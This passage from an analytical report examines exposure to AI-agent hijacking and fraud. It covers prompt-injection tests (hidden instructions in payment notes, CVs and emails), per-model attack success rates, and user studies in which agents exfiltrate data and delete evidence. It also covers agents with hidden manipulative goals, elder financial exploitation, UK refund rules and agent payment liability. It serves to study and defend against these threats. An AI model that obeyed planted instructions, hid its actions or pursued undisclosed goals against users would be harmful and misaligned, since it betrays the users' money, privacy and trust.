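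In other attacks, the agent passes the deception on to its user. *How we helped Bunq secure their financial AI assistant* (Vissers and Van hamme, 2026) describes a test at Bunq, a digital bank with more than 20 million customers. The testers sent an account €0.02, with instructions in the payment's description. When the account holder asked the bank's AI assistant about recent transactions, the assistant could read the description and turn it into a personalised phishing message. The customer's own judgement could still stop the attack, but the message appears inside the bank's app, which customers have good reason to trust. Some people are therefore exposed without having chosen to use an agent.

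A user's risk depends on how much their agent reads. Suppose, using invented figures, that one in 10,000 of the items agents read contains hidden instructions from a stranger, and that agents follow 1% of them. An agent that reads 500 items a day would follow such instructions about once every five and a half years, compared with about once every 550 years for an agent that reads five items a day.

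### Who delegates the most?

Personal agents that can read widely and spend money spread quickly in 2026. Mark Zuckerberg said in October that more than 10 million people in the United States and Canada had set up accounts with Muse, Meta's personal agent, in a month and a half (CNA, *Meta puts Muse agent at heart of AI strategy*, 2026). On 2 December, OpenAI opened its own agents, called Dots, to subscribers paying $20 a month. Dots can browse the web, send email and make purchases through accounts the user connects, according to Fortune's *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse...* (2026).

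The number of accounts doesn't show how much authority people have given their agents, and some give very little. In CBS News' *Should you trust personal AI agents with your money and data?*, cybersecurity expert Hed Kovetz says he would love the help but doesn't trust Muse or Dots with his email, bank details or health records. Someone who uses an agent only to look up restaurants has little to lose if an attacker takes it over.

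Available occupational data suggest that agents are most common in office work. *How are AI agents used?* cites research showing that people use Comet, Perplexity's browser agent, mostly in knowledge-intensive occupations. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (2026), a study of OpenAI's agent Codex, also found that adoption varied by job role.

*Who Delegates to AI?* (2026) estimated adoption by occupation from agent settings files published on GitHub, a site for sharing code. Adoption rose with an occupation's wages, except among the most educated. Whether current AI tools can do a job's tasks accounted for about 44% of the variation in adoption between occupations, while wages and education together accounted for about 35%. People who publish settings files on GitHub are mostly technical, so the study may be little help in identifying who lets an agent do their shopping.

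Usage is also higher in countries with a higher GDP per person. That finding is based on American services such as ChatGPT, Claude and Perplexity, and *How are AI agents used?* notes that there is little evidence from Chinese platforms. None of these figures shows how many people over 60 have connected an agent to a bank account, so we can't tell from them whether older people are more or less exposed in this way.

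Experienced users also tend to give their agents more autonomy. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports on Anthropic's study of its programming agent, Claude Code. New users let the agent work without asking for any approval in about 20% of sessions. After roughly 750 sessions, users did so over 40% of the time, according to Resilient Cyber's *The Human in the Loop Illusion*. Experience may not explain the whole increase, because people who reach 750 sessions may have been more trusting from the start, and the product also improved during the period.

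Even users who keep approval requests switched on approve about 93% of them. Most requests probably deserve approval, so this rate alone doesn't show carelessness. But Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* says that approving so often leads to "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. A request that results from an attack then looks routine to them.

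Experienced users still supervise their agents. In Anthropic's study, they interrupted the agent in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for new users, so with experience users seem to move from approving each step to stepping in when something looks wrong. This works well for ordinary mistakes but badly for an attack designed so that nothing looks wrong.

### Are users of cheap or older models worse protected?

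The chance that an agent follows a stranger's instructions depends heavily on the model that runs it. In *Magentic Marketplace*, Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025) simulated a market in which AI assistants bought from restaurants and building contractors on behalf of customers, while other agents represented the businesses. Some businesses invented awards or customer reviews, spread scare stories about competitors, or inserted text that looked like system instructions telling assistants to choose them.

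Claude Sonnet 4.5 resisted almost every manipulation tactic. GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash resisted most of them, although the most forceful inserted instructions had some effect on Gemini. GPT-4o and two small open-weight models, GPT-OSS-20b and Qwen3-4b, did much worse, and inserted instructions often redirected all their payments to the cheating business. The two small models also paid more to businesses with fake credentials or fake reviews, tricks that work on people too.

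All the models, including the better ones, also chose the first offer they received in 60–100% of cases and almost never chose the third. A business could therefore win customers with a worse deal by answering faster, without hiding any instructions.

Dziemian and colleagues ran a much larger test, a public competition in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts to hijack agents built on 13 models. An attack counted as successful only if the agent carried out the harmful action and its reply met certain criteria, which nearly always included hiding what had happened. About 3% of attempts succeeded. The rate was 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5, the most resistant model, and 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, the least resistant.

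The researchers then replayed 2,679 successful attacks against all the models and two others. The table shows some of the results.

| Model | Share of replayed attacks that worked |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2.5% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 16% |
| Kimi K2, with step-by-step reasoning | 30% |
| Kimi K2, without it | 35% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 45% |
| Nova 1 Premier | 51% |
| Qwen3 VL 235B | 53% |

The gap exaggerates the advantage of the strongest models, because most of the replayed attacks were ones that had succeeded against weaker models. The few attacks that had succeeded against Opus 4.5 worked between 44% and 81% of the time on each of the other models.

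Older models seem to protect their users less. Gemini 3 Pro was much more resistant to attacks than Gemini 2.5 Pro. *Domain-Conditioned Safety in Frontier Computer-Using Agents* (2026) cites browser tests in which attacks succeeded against Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 49% of scenarios, but against its successor, Sonnet 4.6, in only 1.3%.

Only 1% of attempts beat Sonnet 4.5 in the competition, but that figure isn't directly comparable to the 49% from the browser test, which gave attackers several tries at each scenario and counted one success as enough. If attempts were independent, an attacker with 20 tries would have about a 10% chance of succeeding at least once against a model that fails 0.5% of the time, and an 83% chance against one that fails 8.5% of the time.

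The evidence on price is less clear. Within the Claude family, the small model Haiku 4.5 failed slightly more often (1.3%) than the large model Opus 4.5 (0.5%), and open-weight models, which are often cheap to run, were generally weaker. But Haiku did far better than Gemini 2.5 Pro, a much more capable model. Across all models, capability was only weakly correlated with resistance, and the correlation could easily be due to chance. Dziemian and colleagues conclude that the developer's training methods matter more. A cheap model from a developer that trains its models heavily to resist these attacks may therefore be safer than an expensive one from a developer that doesn't.

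Exposure also depends on the task. In the competition, attacks succeeded in 4.8% of attempts on agents that used tools for tasks such as shopping, health care and home automation, compared with 2.5% for programming agents. If this difference holds elsewhere, the same model protects ordinary consumers less than it protects programmers.

All these models are at least a generation behind the best ones on sale in December 2026, so the exact rates are out of date. The attackers also had unusual advantages, since they could see the whole conversation and knew which action they had to trigger. The differences between models are more informative than the rates, but it is unclear who bears the extra risk, because users often don't choose or even know which model their agent runs on, and these tests don't show whether poorer people end up with weaker models.

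### Do users notice that something is wrong?

If the model fails, the user may still catch the problem. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Are You Sure?*, tested how often this happens. They recruited 303 people online and asked each to complete three of nine tasks with the help of an agent. The participants thought they were just trying out the agents, but the researchers had rigged every task. For example:

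- In a hiring task, hidden text in a CV exaggerated a candidate's qualifications.
- In a medical task, the agent reported a dangerously high depression score for a patient who was not severely depressed.
- In a travel task, the agent added $10 to the price of one company's rides so that a competitor looked cheaper.
- In an email task, the agent sent private information to the attacker and then deleted the evidence.

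The agents ran on GPT-4o, which followed the planted instructions in 98.9% of preliminary tests. The experiment therefore measured what people notice once an attack has succeeded. Li and colleagues assigned each participant one of three warnings, asked after each task whether anything had seemed unusual or questionable, and counted "unsure" as noticing.

| Warning | All participants | Technical professionals | Others |
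|---|---|---|---|
| One notice at the start | 8.6% (47 of 549) | 6.8% (14 of 207) | 9.6% (33 of 342) |
| Reminder beside every reply | 20.0% (36 of 180) | 18.4% (16 of 87) | 21.5% (20 of 93) |
| Alert that interrupts the task | 25.0% (45 of 180) | 22.2% (14 of 63) | 26.5% (31 of 117) |

The article describes these percentages as shares of participants, but they correspond to whole numbers only as shares of completed tasks (three per person). The counts in brackets are based on that reading. Of the 303 people, 85 (28%) noticed something at least once. Far fewer understood what had happened. People correctly described the attack in only 2.7% of cases with the notice at the start and 17.2% with the interrupting alert.

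Li and colleagues call the poorer results of technical professionals the "expert's paradox". They suggest that experts concentrate on the quality of an agent's work and assume the agent is working for them. That is plausible, but the sample is small. Even if expertise made no difference, a gap as large as the one seen with the notice at the start would arise by chance about a quarter of the time. Professionals also noticed less often under the other two warnings, but the combined gap across all three would still arise by chance about one time in six. Both calculations treat one person's three tasks as independent, which makes the evidence look stronger than it is.

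The professionals may also have had harder tasks. According to one passage in the article, groups of tasks were assigned at random, but according to another, the group with programming and medical tasks went to people with relevant backgrounds. Within one programming task, where the agent recommended a malicious software package, professionals noticed in 0% of cases and others in 8.1%, a difference of probably about three people.

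Even if the paradox is real, it hardly affects who is most exposed. With the notice at the start, professionals missed 93% of attacks and everyone else missed 90%, which would make a professional's expected loss about 3% higher. In the competition, the success rate of attacks varied 17-fold between models, and the amount people delegate can vary even more.

Education had a larger effect. People with a master's degree or doctorate noticed in 4.6% of cases, compared with 10.7% for those with less education, a difference unlikely to be due to chance. People under 35 noticed in 9.4% of cases and those aged 35 or over in 5.5%. But the figures for age and education add up to only 75 cases of noticing, compared with 128 in the table, so the two analyses must have used different counting methods.

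The experiment provides almost no evidence about older people. About 70% of participants were under 35, and only 20 (6.6%) were 55 or over. Most participants also used AI daily or frequently. An 80-year-old whose grandchild has set up an agent for them might notice even less, or might distrust the agent and check everything.

People who noticed an attack had started with slightly less trust in AI than those who didn't, and more of them had previously had problems with it (81% compared with 65%). They were no more confident that they could spot problems, so confidence seems to be a poor guide to who is protected.

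### What the warnings achieved

The reminders and alerts at least doubled the share of attacks that people noticed, and the notice at the start may have failed mainly because only 24% of people remembered seeing it. However, the three groups had about 100 people each according to the text, but 183, 60 and 60 according to the tables. Random assignment would rarely produce groups as unequal as those in the tables, so other differences between the groups may have affected the results.

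The alerts worked best where checking was easy. The share of people who noticed rose from 6% with the notice at the start to 40% with the alert in the cover-letter task, and from 10% to 50% in the web-search task. It rose less in the travel task (8% to 15%) and the email task (9% to 15%). The alert group probably had about 20 people per task, so 15% is about three people. If the pattern is real, alerts help least with the tasks in which an agent is most likely to handle money or private messages.

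Warnings may also reassure people. Among participants who missed the attack, those who had seen reminders or alerts often ended up trusting agents more. One said the alert "improved my overall sense of safety".

Alerts would probably work less well outside the experiment. Every task contained an attack, so participants never saw an alert about a harmless page. *BrowseSafe++* (2026) tested how well 16 models could spot hidden instructions in web pages, using pairs of pages that differed only in whether they contained an attack. Even leading models raised many false alarms. People who see many false alarms will probably start to dismiss real alerts too.

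Without harmless tasks for comparison, it is also impossible to say how many people would have reported something unusual when there was no attack. Some of those who answered "unsure" may have noticed an ordinary mistake by the agent instead of the attack, so the true detection rates could be even lower.

Li and colleagues also argue that people recognise risky tasks but don't act on that knowledge. Participants rated the attack in the medical task as the most serious, at 4.33 out of 5, yet noticed it only 7.3% of the time. But the published questionnaire describes the manipulation before asking how serious it is, so the ratings are little evidence of what participants knew while doing the task.

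### Attacks outside the laboratory

Criminals have begun to try these techniques. *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the security company Zscaler found websites with hidden text meant to push AI agents into making cryptocurrency payments. *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (Underhill, 2026) reports that criminals are developing tools for such attacks. Researchers also keep finding new weaknesses. According to *AI agent security* (Constantin, 2026), four teams broke AI agents in four different ways within ten days in July 2026.

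Some attackers choose victims who have authority over money, unlike those who hide text on a web page for any agent to find. *Prompt Injection Goes After the Inbox* (Trent, 2026) describes a campaign that the company Sublime Security observed in October 2026. The emails contained fake invoices for about $88,000 and were sent in the names of the targeted companies' founders or chief executives. Most recipients were financial controllers, who oversee a company's payments. A person reading the email would have seen an ordinary invoice fraud, but it also contained hidden instructions for any AI agent that read the inbox, so it could succeed by deceiving either the controller or the controller's agent.

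These reports describe attempts and demonstrations, not confirmed losses, so they don't show how many users have lost money or who they were. Many losses may never be recorded. Someone whose AI travel agent quietly makes one company look $10 more expensive has no reason to complain. A large unauthorised payment is much easier to notice, but the victim may blame a stolen password, and a fraud survey that asks about suspicious calls and messages would miss the cause. Future figures will probably understate small losses most.

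### Is the victim a person, a machine or both?

Some criminologists argue that theories centred on people can't describe victims like these. *The hybrid victim* (Van der Wagen and Pieters, 2018) made this argument before AI agents existed, using examples such as malicious software that locked at least 65,000 computers in the Netherlands. The offenders bought advertising space on ordinary websites, including newspaper and library sites. Clicking an advertisement connected the user's computer to a server that looked for weaknesses in it and installed the software. The computer then displayed a fake police notice demanding €100.

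The crime needed a poorly protected advertising system, a computer with a security flaw, a click, and a user who believed the notice. Van der Wagen and Pieters argue that it makes little sense to call any one of these the vulnerable target. They draw on actor-network theory, which treats people and objects alike as participants in a network, and propose three concepts:

- **Victim composition** means that the target is a combination of people and technology, and that its vulnerability comes from how they fit together.
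- **Victim delegation** means that the offender gets others to do part of the work, including the victim's own machine.
- **Victim translation** means that roles change during the crime, so a target can become a tool for attacking someone else.

The risk from a compromised agent depends on the developer's training, the user's settings and a stranger's web page, and none of these is enough to create it alone. The agent's role also changes quickly. In Li and colleagues' email task, it begins as the user's assistant, becomes the attacker's target, and then steals the user's information and destroys the evidence.

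A routine activity theorist can reply that the theory has never required targets or guardians to be people, so an agent can be the target and a filter that removes hidden instructions can be a guardian. Because the theory explains events more than types of people, researchers can also use it to break a complicated attack into steps and identify the target and the missing guardian at each step.

The idea of convergence may work better here than it does for scams. Yar objected that offenders and victims don't meet at particular places and times online. But a compromised agent and its attacker often have a clear meeting point, because the attacker leaves instructions on a particular page and the agent later visits it.

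The theory can therefore describe these attacks, but only if the same agent can be a target at one moment and the offender's tool at the next. It also has an advantage for estimating risk, because it identifies things to count. Van der Wagen and Pieters describe actor-network theory as a lens rather than a theory in the traditional sense, and their concepts don't predict which combinations of person and machine are most at risk.

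Their criticism applies more strongly to how criminologists use routine activity theory. Surveys of cybercrime victims mostly cover people's habits and personalities. Two people could report the same impulsiveness and hours online, but one might have an agent that reads every incoming email and can make payments, while the other's can only check the weather. To estimate their risk, researchers would have to ask what the agent reads, which accounts it can use, when it asks for approval and which model runs it. Many users wouldn't know which model runs their agent, so researchers would need data from the companies that provide the agents.

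## Who can step in to protect an exposed user, and does it help?

A relative, a bank, a filter or another AI system may be able to stop manipulation. The best evidence that any of these works comes from Britain, where banks must now refund most victims of one common kind of fraud, and losses to it have fallen by about a fifth. Relatives protect people less than one might expect, partly because victims don't tell them and some relatives are the offenders. An AI tool that exposes manipulation did very well in a recent trial, but it had information that a real tool would lack.

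### Victims of strangers and victims of relatives

Elder abuse researchers separate fraud, which strangers commit, from financial exploitation, which relatives, carers and friends commit. Marti DeLiema, who later led the postal study of repeat victims, compared the two using routine activity theory. Her summary of the study, *Fraud versus financial abuse and the influence of social relationships*, draws on police and caseworker reports, medical records and psychologists' assessments from an elder abuse forensic centre in California. She selected 53 cases from a pool of 924, according to Parti (2023), in *What is a capable guardian to older fraud victims?*

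DeLiema and Beach (2018), in *The Impact of Social Relationships on Elder Financial Victimization*, give these figures:

| | Victims of strangers (28) | Victims of trusted people (25) |
|---|---|---|
| Average loss, where known | $619,000 | $199,000 |
| Severe memory impairment | 62% | 58% |
| Severely impaired financial capacity | 54% | 64% |
| Needed a mobility aid | 33% | 60% |

The two groups were about equally impaired, but victims of strangers were less likely to have children and had fewer relatives nearby. Most of them had no trusted person helping with care or money when the fraudster appeared.

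One was Mr L, a 73-year-old who had never married and lived alone. A 35-year-old woman approached him outside a supermarket, became his "girlfriend" and persuaded him to invest in renovating houses in Las Vegas. She and a friend abducted him for two weeks and got him to borrow against his home. Over three years she took $150,000 and ran up another $14,000 on credit cards.

These results fit the idea that relatives keep strangers away, but the comparison can't establish it. Someone without children can't be exploited by them, so victims of relatives will tend to have more family than victims of strangers, even if families prevent no fraud. The study also didn't include a group of people who had experienced neither crime.

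The postal study by DeLiema and colleagues is a somewhat better test, because it compares people who reported many frauds with people who reported few. Neither living with others nor frequent contact with friends and family made a clear difference. People who more often asked someone they trusted for financial advice reported about 10% more frauds for each point on a four-point scale, though this could be due to chance. They may have started asking because of an earlier fraud, and some may have heard about a fraudulent investment from the people they trusted.

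The quality of relationships may matter more than their number. DeLiema and Beach describe a telephone survey of about 900 older people around Pittsburgh that asked about signs of exploitation, such as missing cheques. People who felt well supported reported fewer of these signs, while people with larger social networks reported more. The additional risk came from friends, neighbours and other non-relatives. People with many such contacts and little support had the highest risk, presumably because they knew many people who could exploit them and few who would object. Exploitation could also make people feel less supported, so the survey can't show which came first.

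### When the guardian is the offender

In five American surveys that DeLiema and Beach compare, 3.5% to 5.2% of older people reported that someone they trusted had exploited them in the past year. That is close to the 5.4% estimated for fraud by strangers, so a relative with access to an older person's money is a common source of risk as well as protection.

Different services deal with different offenders. *Trust and Betrayal Trauma in Older Adult Financial Exploitation* (Hall, Lichtenberg and Gomez, 2023) describes a programme for exploited older people. About a third of its 95 clients had been exploited by people they trusted. At an agency that handles all kinds of elder abuse, adult children made up 59% of the 206 offenders (*Identifying Interventions and Their Efficacy as Used by a Community Agency*).

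*Perpetrator Demographics Associated With Adult Protective Services—Confirmed Financial Exploitation Cases* (Enzler, Reyes-Ortiz and Burnett, 2019) analysed more than 16,000 reports of exploitation. Investigators were more likely to confirm a report if the suspect was a grandchild (2.7 times the odds), a son (1.75) or a daughter (1.6). A history of drug abuse raised the odds about as much as being a grandchild. These odds don't show how often grandchildren steal from their grandparents, because theft by a relative may be easier to prove.

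Some offenders have legal authority over the victim's money. *Preliminary Findings on Family Perpetrators as Designated Surrogate Decision Makers* (Bolkan, Teaster and colleagues, 2019) covers 450 substantiated cases of abuse by people such as guardians and holders of a power of attorney, which lets one person manage another's affairs.

In one case from DeLiema's files, Mrs K's grandson moved in as her carer after her husband died. He had a gambling problem, forged 41 of her cheques and opened credit cards in her name. Mrs K's daughter had power of attorney and might have stopped him, but he hid the bank statements from both women.

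None of these studies covers AI agents, but an agent could make such a theft easier to hide. Suppose the grandson had set up an agent to pay Mrs K's bills and then misused it. He would normally have been the person to catch a compromised agent. He would also have chosen which accounts it could use and whose phone received its approval requests. The agent could have filed the bank's alerts where she would never look. Its payments would have come from her account under her login, so there would have been no forged signatures to compare. If she had noticed a payment, he could have blamed a software error.

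DeLiema recommends naming several people to manage an older person's money, stating exactly what each may do, and using view-only accounts instead of giving one relative full access. The same division would suit an AI agent, with one relative setting it up and another receiving a record of every payment directly from the bank. With view-only access, Mrs K's daughter would not have depended on statements that came through her son.

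### How manipulators keep guardians away

DeLiema and Beach describe a typical fraud by a stranger in five steps. The offender befriends the victim, promises something, isolates the victim, makes the victim fully dependent, and then takes the assets and disappears. Isolation therefore makes some people easier to defraud, but offenders also create it. In some of DeLiema's cases, the offender limited whom the victim saw even though the two had only ever spoken by telephone.

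Secrecy is an easier way to keep others from stepping in. According to DeLiema and colleagues, scammers tell people to keep the relationship secret and to lie to bankers and shop staff about suspicious payments. In the "grandparent scam", a caller pretends to be a grandchild who urgently needs money, perhaps for bail, and begs the victim not to tell the parents. The victim has little time to check the story and is discouraged from asking the people who could expose the lie most quickly.

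This may explain why living with others did not protect people in the postal study, since relatives can't object to a payment they don't know about. In Parti's survey of 2,589 Americans, 64% of victims aged 55 and over had asked nobody for help, compared with 14% of younger victims. However, the survey counted 40% of its older participants as victims, which suggests that many had only received a scam call or email and may not have needed help.

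AI agents have done some of this too. In the experiment on customer-service assistants with hidden goals, one model discouraged a patient from getting a second opinion before spinal surgery. Companion apps have tried to make users feel guilty for saying goodbye, which may keep users from spending that time with other people. But the customer-service assistant was following a business's instructions, and keeping someone in a chat is very different from telling them to lie to their family.

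There is less evidence on whether a scam agent would demand secrecy without being told to. In the week-long WhatsApp trial, the agent only had to get volunteers to install a free app, so it had little reason to hide anything from their relatives. A fraudster could instruct an agent to demand secrecy, since human scammers already know it works.

### Payment delays, filters and training

Banks can interrupt a fraud because they see the payment even if the family doesn't. British banks may now delay some payments for up to 72 hours if they have reasonable grounds to suspect a scam and need time to contact the customer, according to HM Treasury's *Modernising Payment Services Regulation* (2026). DeLiema and Beach describe US legal protections for financial advisers who pause an older client's transaction and contact a trusted relative. Neither source measures how many losses these pauses prevent.

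A delay should work best against scams that rely on urgency. If a scammer impersonates a woman's grandson, for example, three days gives her time to reach the real one. A delay is less likely to change the mind of someone who has spent four months falling in love with a fictitious investor, and who may have rehearsed answers to the bank's questions. DeLiema warns that victims often resist ending contact because the offender has become their main companion.

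Delays might work better when the user's own agent has been compromised, because a bank that calls about a payment the agent made on a stranger's instructions reaches a customer who has not been deceived. But it is hard for the bank to know which payments to question. The law firm Freshfields (2026) warns that legitimate agents can produce in seconds the pattern of activity that banks' fraud systems look for. If banks stop too many harmless payments, customers will probably get annoyed and approve everything.

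Filters on phones and computers could prevent some attempts from reaching anyone, but surveys are a poor way to measure this. In Parti's survey, victims used more protective measures, such as antivirus software and credit freezes, than other people did, and some had adopted them because of an earlier scam. Older victims were less likely than younger ones to freeze their credit (25% compared with 46%), although more of them had antivirus software, which does little to stop a caller from persuading someone to transfer money.

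In the postal study, DeLiema and colleagues analysed each risky habit separately and found that staying on the line with telemarketers was clearly associated with more frauds, while answering unknown callers was not. A phone that helps its owner end a suspicious call might therefore protect people better than one that only labels unknown numbers.

Training aims to make people less susceptible, so they have less need of a guardian. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* cites a meta-analysis of experiments that warned people about persuasion or let them practise resisting it. The average effect was 0.35 to 0.43 standard deviations. If resistance follows a normal distribution, the average person who was warned or given practice would resist better than roughly 64% to 67% of people who were not. That is a useful improvement, but the experiments measured resistance to persuasion, not money lost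 to fraud. It is unclear how long the effect of one session lasts.

Phishing tests also show that training leaves many people unprotected. The German university's employees clicked on 24% of the hand-personalised emails even though they had recently received training materials. Training has to reach people before the fraudster does, and it may not help someone whose judgement is already declining.

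### Making banks refund victims

Since October 2024, British rules have required banks to refund most victims of authorised push payment (APP) fraud, in which a fraudster tricks someone into sending a bank transfer. The sending and receiving banks share the cost. Refunds reduce victims' unrecovered losses and give banks a financial reason to stop more of these payments.

In July 2026, the consultancy Frontier Economics estimated that the rules had reduced losses on payments sent through Faster Payments, Britain's system for near-instant transfers, by around 21%, or £73 million a year (Regulation Tomorrow, 2026). According to the Payment Systems Regulator (PSR), the rules also prevented nearly 35,000 scams and raised the refund rate for all claims from 54% to 65%.

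Those figures imply that yearly losses fell from about £350 million to £275 million. If the refund rates apply to the amount of money as well as the number of claims, the part that victims bore fell by 40%, from about £160 million to £96 million.

Some of this improvement may have other causes. Frontier Economics' *Independent Evaluation of APP Scam Policies* (2026) finds that banks had been strengthening their controls since 2023, partly for reasons other than the refund rules. Banks with the most fraud improved more, which the regulator regards as a sign that the incentives work, but banks with unusually bad figures would tend to improve somewhat anyway. Frontier also warns in *Payment scam policies reduce fraud and improve consumer protection* that some fraud may have moved to payment methods outside the rules, though it thinks the benefits probably outweigh this.

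Refunds could also make customers careless, since someone else now pays for their mistakes, a problem economists call moral hazard. A&O Shearman's *UK PSR independent review of APP reimbursement policy* (2026) reports that the evaluation found no evidence of significant moral hazard. The regulator's data also did not show that people had become significantly less cautious. In the first quarter of 2026, banks rejected only about 2% of claims because the customer had not been careful enough (Plenitude Consulting's *PSR Publishes Q1 2026 APP Scams Reimbursement Dashboard*).

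In the first 18 months, victims got back 88% of the money covered by the rules, or £316 million (PSR, 2026). But nearly a third of the 438,300 claims fell outside the rules. Which?'s *How scam refund rules are reducing fraud*, a consumer guide, lists card payments, international transfers and cryptocurrency transactions among the exclusions. Someone who buys cryptocurrency and sends it to a fake investment platform, as many victims of romance-baiting do, may therefore get nothing.

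The rules treat vulnerable customers slightly better. A bank can deduct £50 or £100 from a refund unless it considers the customer vulnerable. Without that exemption, a person who lost £90 might get nothing back. For large losses, the exemption matters less than the maximum refund of £85,000. The regulator had planned a maximum of £415,000 but lowered it after parts of the banking industry objected. A retired person who loses £230,000 can recover at most 37% of it, so people with the largest losses get the least complete protection.

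### Who pays when an agent makes the payment?

When an AI agent pays a fraudster, it is less clear whether anyone authorised the payment than when a scam victim decides to send the money themselves.

RUSI's *AI is Becoming a Fraud Intermediary. Are Payment Rules Ready?*, a commentary published by a British think tank in December 2026, imagines a tiny business whose AI agent pays routine invoices below £1,000. A fraudster emails an invoice with hidden text giving new bank details, and the agent sends the money there. British law offers the owner two possible ways to recover it:

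- **A refund for an unauthorised payment.** The bank must refund a payment to which the customer never consented. But customers can consent in advance, so the bank can argue that the owner did so by giving the agent permission to pay invoices. The owner can reply that permission to pay suppliers does not cover payments to a thief.
- **A refund for APP fraud.** The business is small enough to qualify. But the rules cover fraudsters who "manipulate, deceive or persuade a consumer", and this fraudster deceived software.

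So the loss could fall outside both sets of rules. The argument also depends on facts the bank may not have. PYMNTS's *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers’ Instructions* (2026) reports that a bank may see what a shopping agent spent but not what the customer authorised. An agent that can pay only existing suppliers, using verified bank details, would leave less to dispute than one that can choose whom to pay.

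British authorities know about the gap but had not closed it by late 2026. The Treasury's July consultation asks whether the rules on consent, authentication and liability need to change for payments by agents (Ashfords' *When an AI agent makes the wrong payment, who carries the loss?*). According to *FCA sets out expectations for agentic AI in financial services* (Albu, 2026), the Financial Conduct Authority, which regulates financial firms, told firms in November that it expected them to work out how to recognise agents and check what customers have allowed those agents to do. It also asked firms to consider whether to accept payments from agents at all, and what liabilities they would take on if they did.

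American law appears less favourable to the user. The law firm Goodwin concludes in *Authorizing Agentic Payments* (2026) that the law presumes a consumer authorised a transfer from their account if they gave an agent the credentials to make payments, even if the agent goes beyond what they intended. The consumer is then responsible unless they had told the bank that they had withdrawn the agent's permission, or the bank broke its own security procedures. They may still have a claim against the company that supplied the agent, though Goodwin considers that question more uncertain.

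Congress passed the underlying law in 1978, with human helpers in mind. Under an older version of the regulation, *12 C.F.R. Part 205*, a transfer does not count as "unauthorized" if the customer gave the person who made it the means of access and has not yet notified the bank. The official commentary gives a family member as an example (*12 C.F.R. Supplement I to Part 205*). An older woman who gives her grandson her card and PIN is therefore in much the same position as a user whose agent exceeds its instructions. If the grandson also runs her agent, she may not know that there is any permission to revoke.

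Not all lawyers expect customers to bear these losses. Lande (2026) argues that purchases by AI agents could greatly increase banks' liability under the same law. The CBA, an American bank trade association, says it is uncertain how existing consumer protections apply to agents. One possible reason is that the regulation refers to a "person" with access to the account, and an AI agent may not count as one. Until courts or regulators settle this, users should probably assume they could bear the loss themselves.

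### Can AI act as a guardian?

An AI system could monitor a conversation as it happens, which a bank or family member can't do. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, published in October 2026, tested this idea with an interface that points out manipulation in a chat.

The researchers recruited 500 American adults and analysed the responses of 488, who had asked an AI agent for advice on a topic such as managing money. The agent had a harmful hidden goal, such as steering the person towards high-risk financial decisions. Everyone talked to the same agent, but about half the participants also received disclosures from the interface, called DISARM. It worked as follows:

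1. After the agent's third reply, a notice appeared that the chatbot could be manipulative, and a short tutorial explained the interface.
2. A small tag under each manipulative reply named the kind of pressure the agent was using: emotional, cognitive or social.
3. Users who clicked on a reply saw the manipulative phrase highlighted, with an explanation of the tactic and the hidden incentive it might serve.
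4. A summary that users could open at any time showed how many replies had used such tactics.

Participants rated how true a statement was, from 0 to 100, before and after the conversation. Without the interface, their ratings moved an average of 15.3 points towards the agent's goal, compared with 3.3 points, or 78% less, with it. This 12-point difference is large, and the true difference is probably between 8 and 16 points.

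Participants with the interface also trusted the agent less, but the interface had a smaller effect on whether they planned to follow the agent's advice. About 40% of all their messages, including those sent before the notice appeared, showed no resistance, and fewer than 5% confronted the agent about its motives. They mostly argued with its claims or asked for something more specific. If a guardian only labels manipulation, some people may therefore know they are being pushed and still go along with it.

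The interface took its labels from a plan the agent wrote before each reply, stating which tactic and incentive it would use. A fraudster's agent would not supply such a plan. When the researchers tried to detect manipulation from the text alone, an AI classifier barely agreed with human annotators (0.01 to 0.11, where 0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect agreement). The two humans agreed only moderately with each other (0.35 to 0.49), so the task is hard for people as well. Detectors trained to find exploitation in customer-service chats did better but still missed many cases.

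The trial also had no group that talked to an honest agent, so it can't show how often a false alarm would lead people to reject good advice. People who are told that a chatbot is manipulative might resist anything it recommends. The trial also can't show whether the tags and explanations helped, or whether the first notice alone would have been enough.

False alarms would be a serious problem in ordinary use. Suppose that 1% of 10,000 conversations are manipulative, and a detector catches 80% of those but also flags 5% of the honest ones. It would raise 80 correct alarms and 495 false ones, so 86% of its warnings would be wrong. Users would soon ignore the warnings, or stop trusting advice that could have helped them.

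It is also unclear whether the interface would protect the people who most need a guardian. Only 14 participants were aged 66 or over, and the results are not broken down by loneliness or cognitive decline. Someone who struggles to follow a conversation may find it even harder with tags, highlights and a summary panel added. Participants also had to send at least seven messages, although the safest response to a manipulative agent may be to leave.

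### When the protective agent fails

A guardian agent has to read the messages it checks, including those from attackers. An attacker who hides instructions in an email to hijack a user's assistant can also include instructions for the guardian to treat the email as safe.

Using two AI systems helps much less if the same attacks fool both. Suppose an assistant follows 5% of hidden instructions and a guardian misses 5%. If their failures are independent, only 0.25% of attacks get past both. But if the guardian misses half of the attacks that fool the assistant, 2.5% get through, ten times as many. Running the guardian on a different model doesn't guarantee independence. In the large competition on hijacking agents, the few attacks that beat the most resistant model often worked on the others too.

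The company that supplies the guardian may also have a hidden goal. A shopping assistant could warn about manipulation by competitors but overlook its owner's, and customers would find that bias hard to recognise. Even a guardian with no hidden goal can make people less careful. The DISARM paper warns of a "protective honeypot", an interface that points out manipulation while reassuring users that it is safe to keep talking. In the earlier experiment with compromised agents, people who missed an attack despite reminders or alerts often trusted agents more afterwards.

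DeLiema's advice about relatives also applies here. A guardian with view-only access can warn the user and a trusted person, but an attacker who takes it over can't use it to empty an account. Letting it delay payments would make it more useful, but it might hold up the rent by mistake. Letting it move money to a "safe" account would recreate the danger it was meant to prevent.

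## Can the most exposed users be identified in advance, and should protection be aimed at them?

The most exposed users can be identified in advance only roughly. In the best test so far of whether a questionnaire can predict fraud, about seven in eight of the people with high scores reported no fraud afterwards. Such a weak predictor may help a bank decide whom to phone, but it is a poor reason to restrict what someone does with their own money. A regulator can ban a manipulative practice without knowing whom it would harm.

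### How well questionnaires predict fraud

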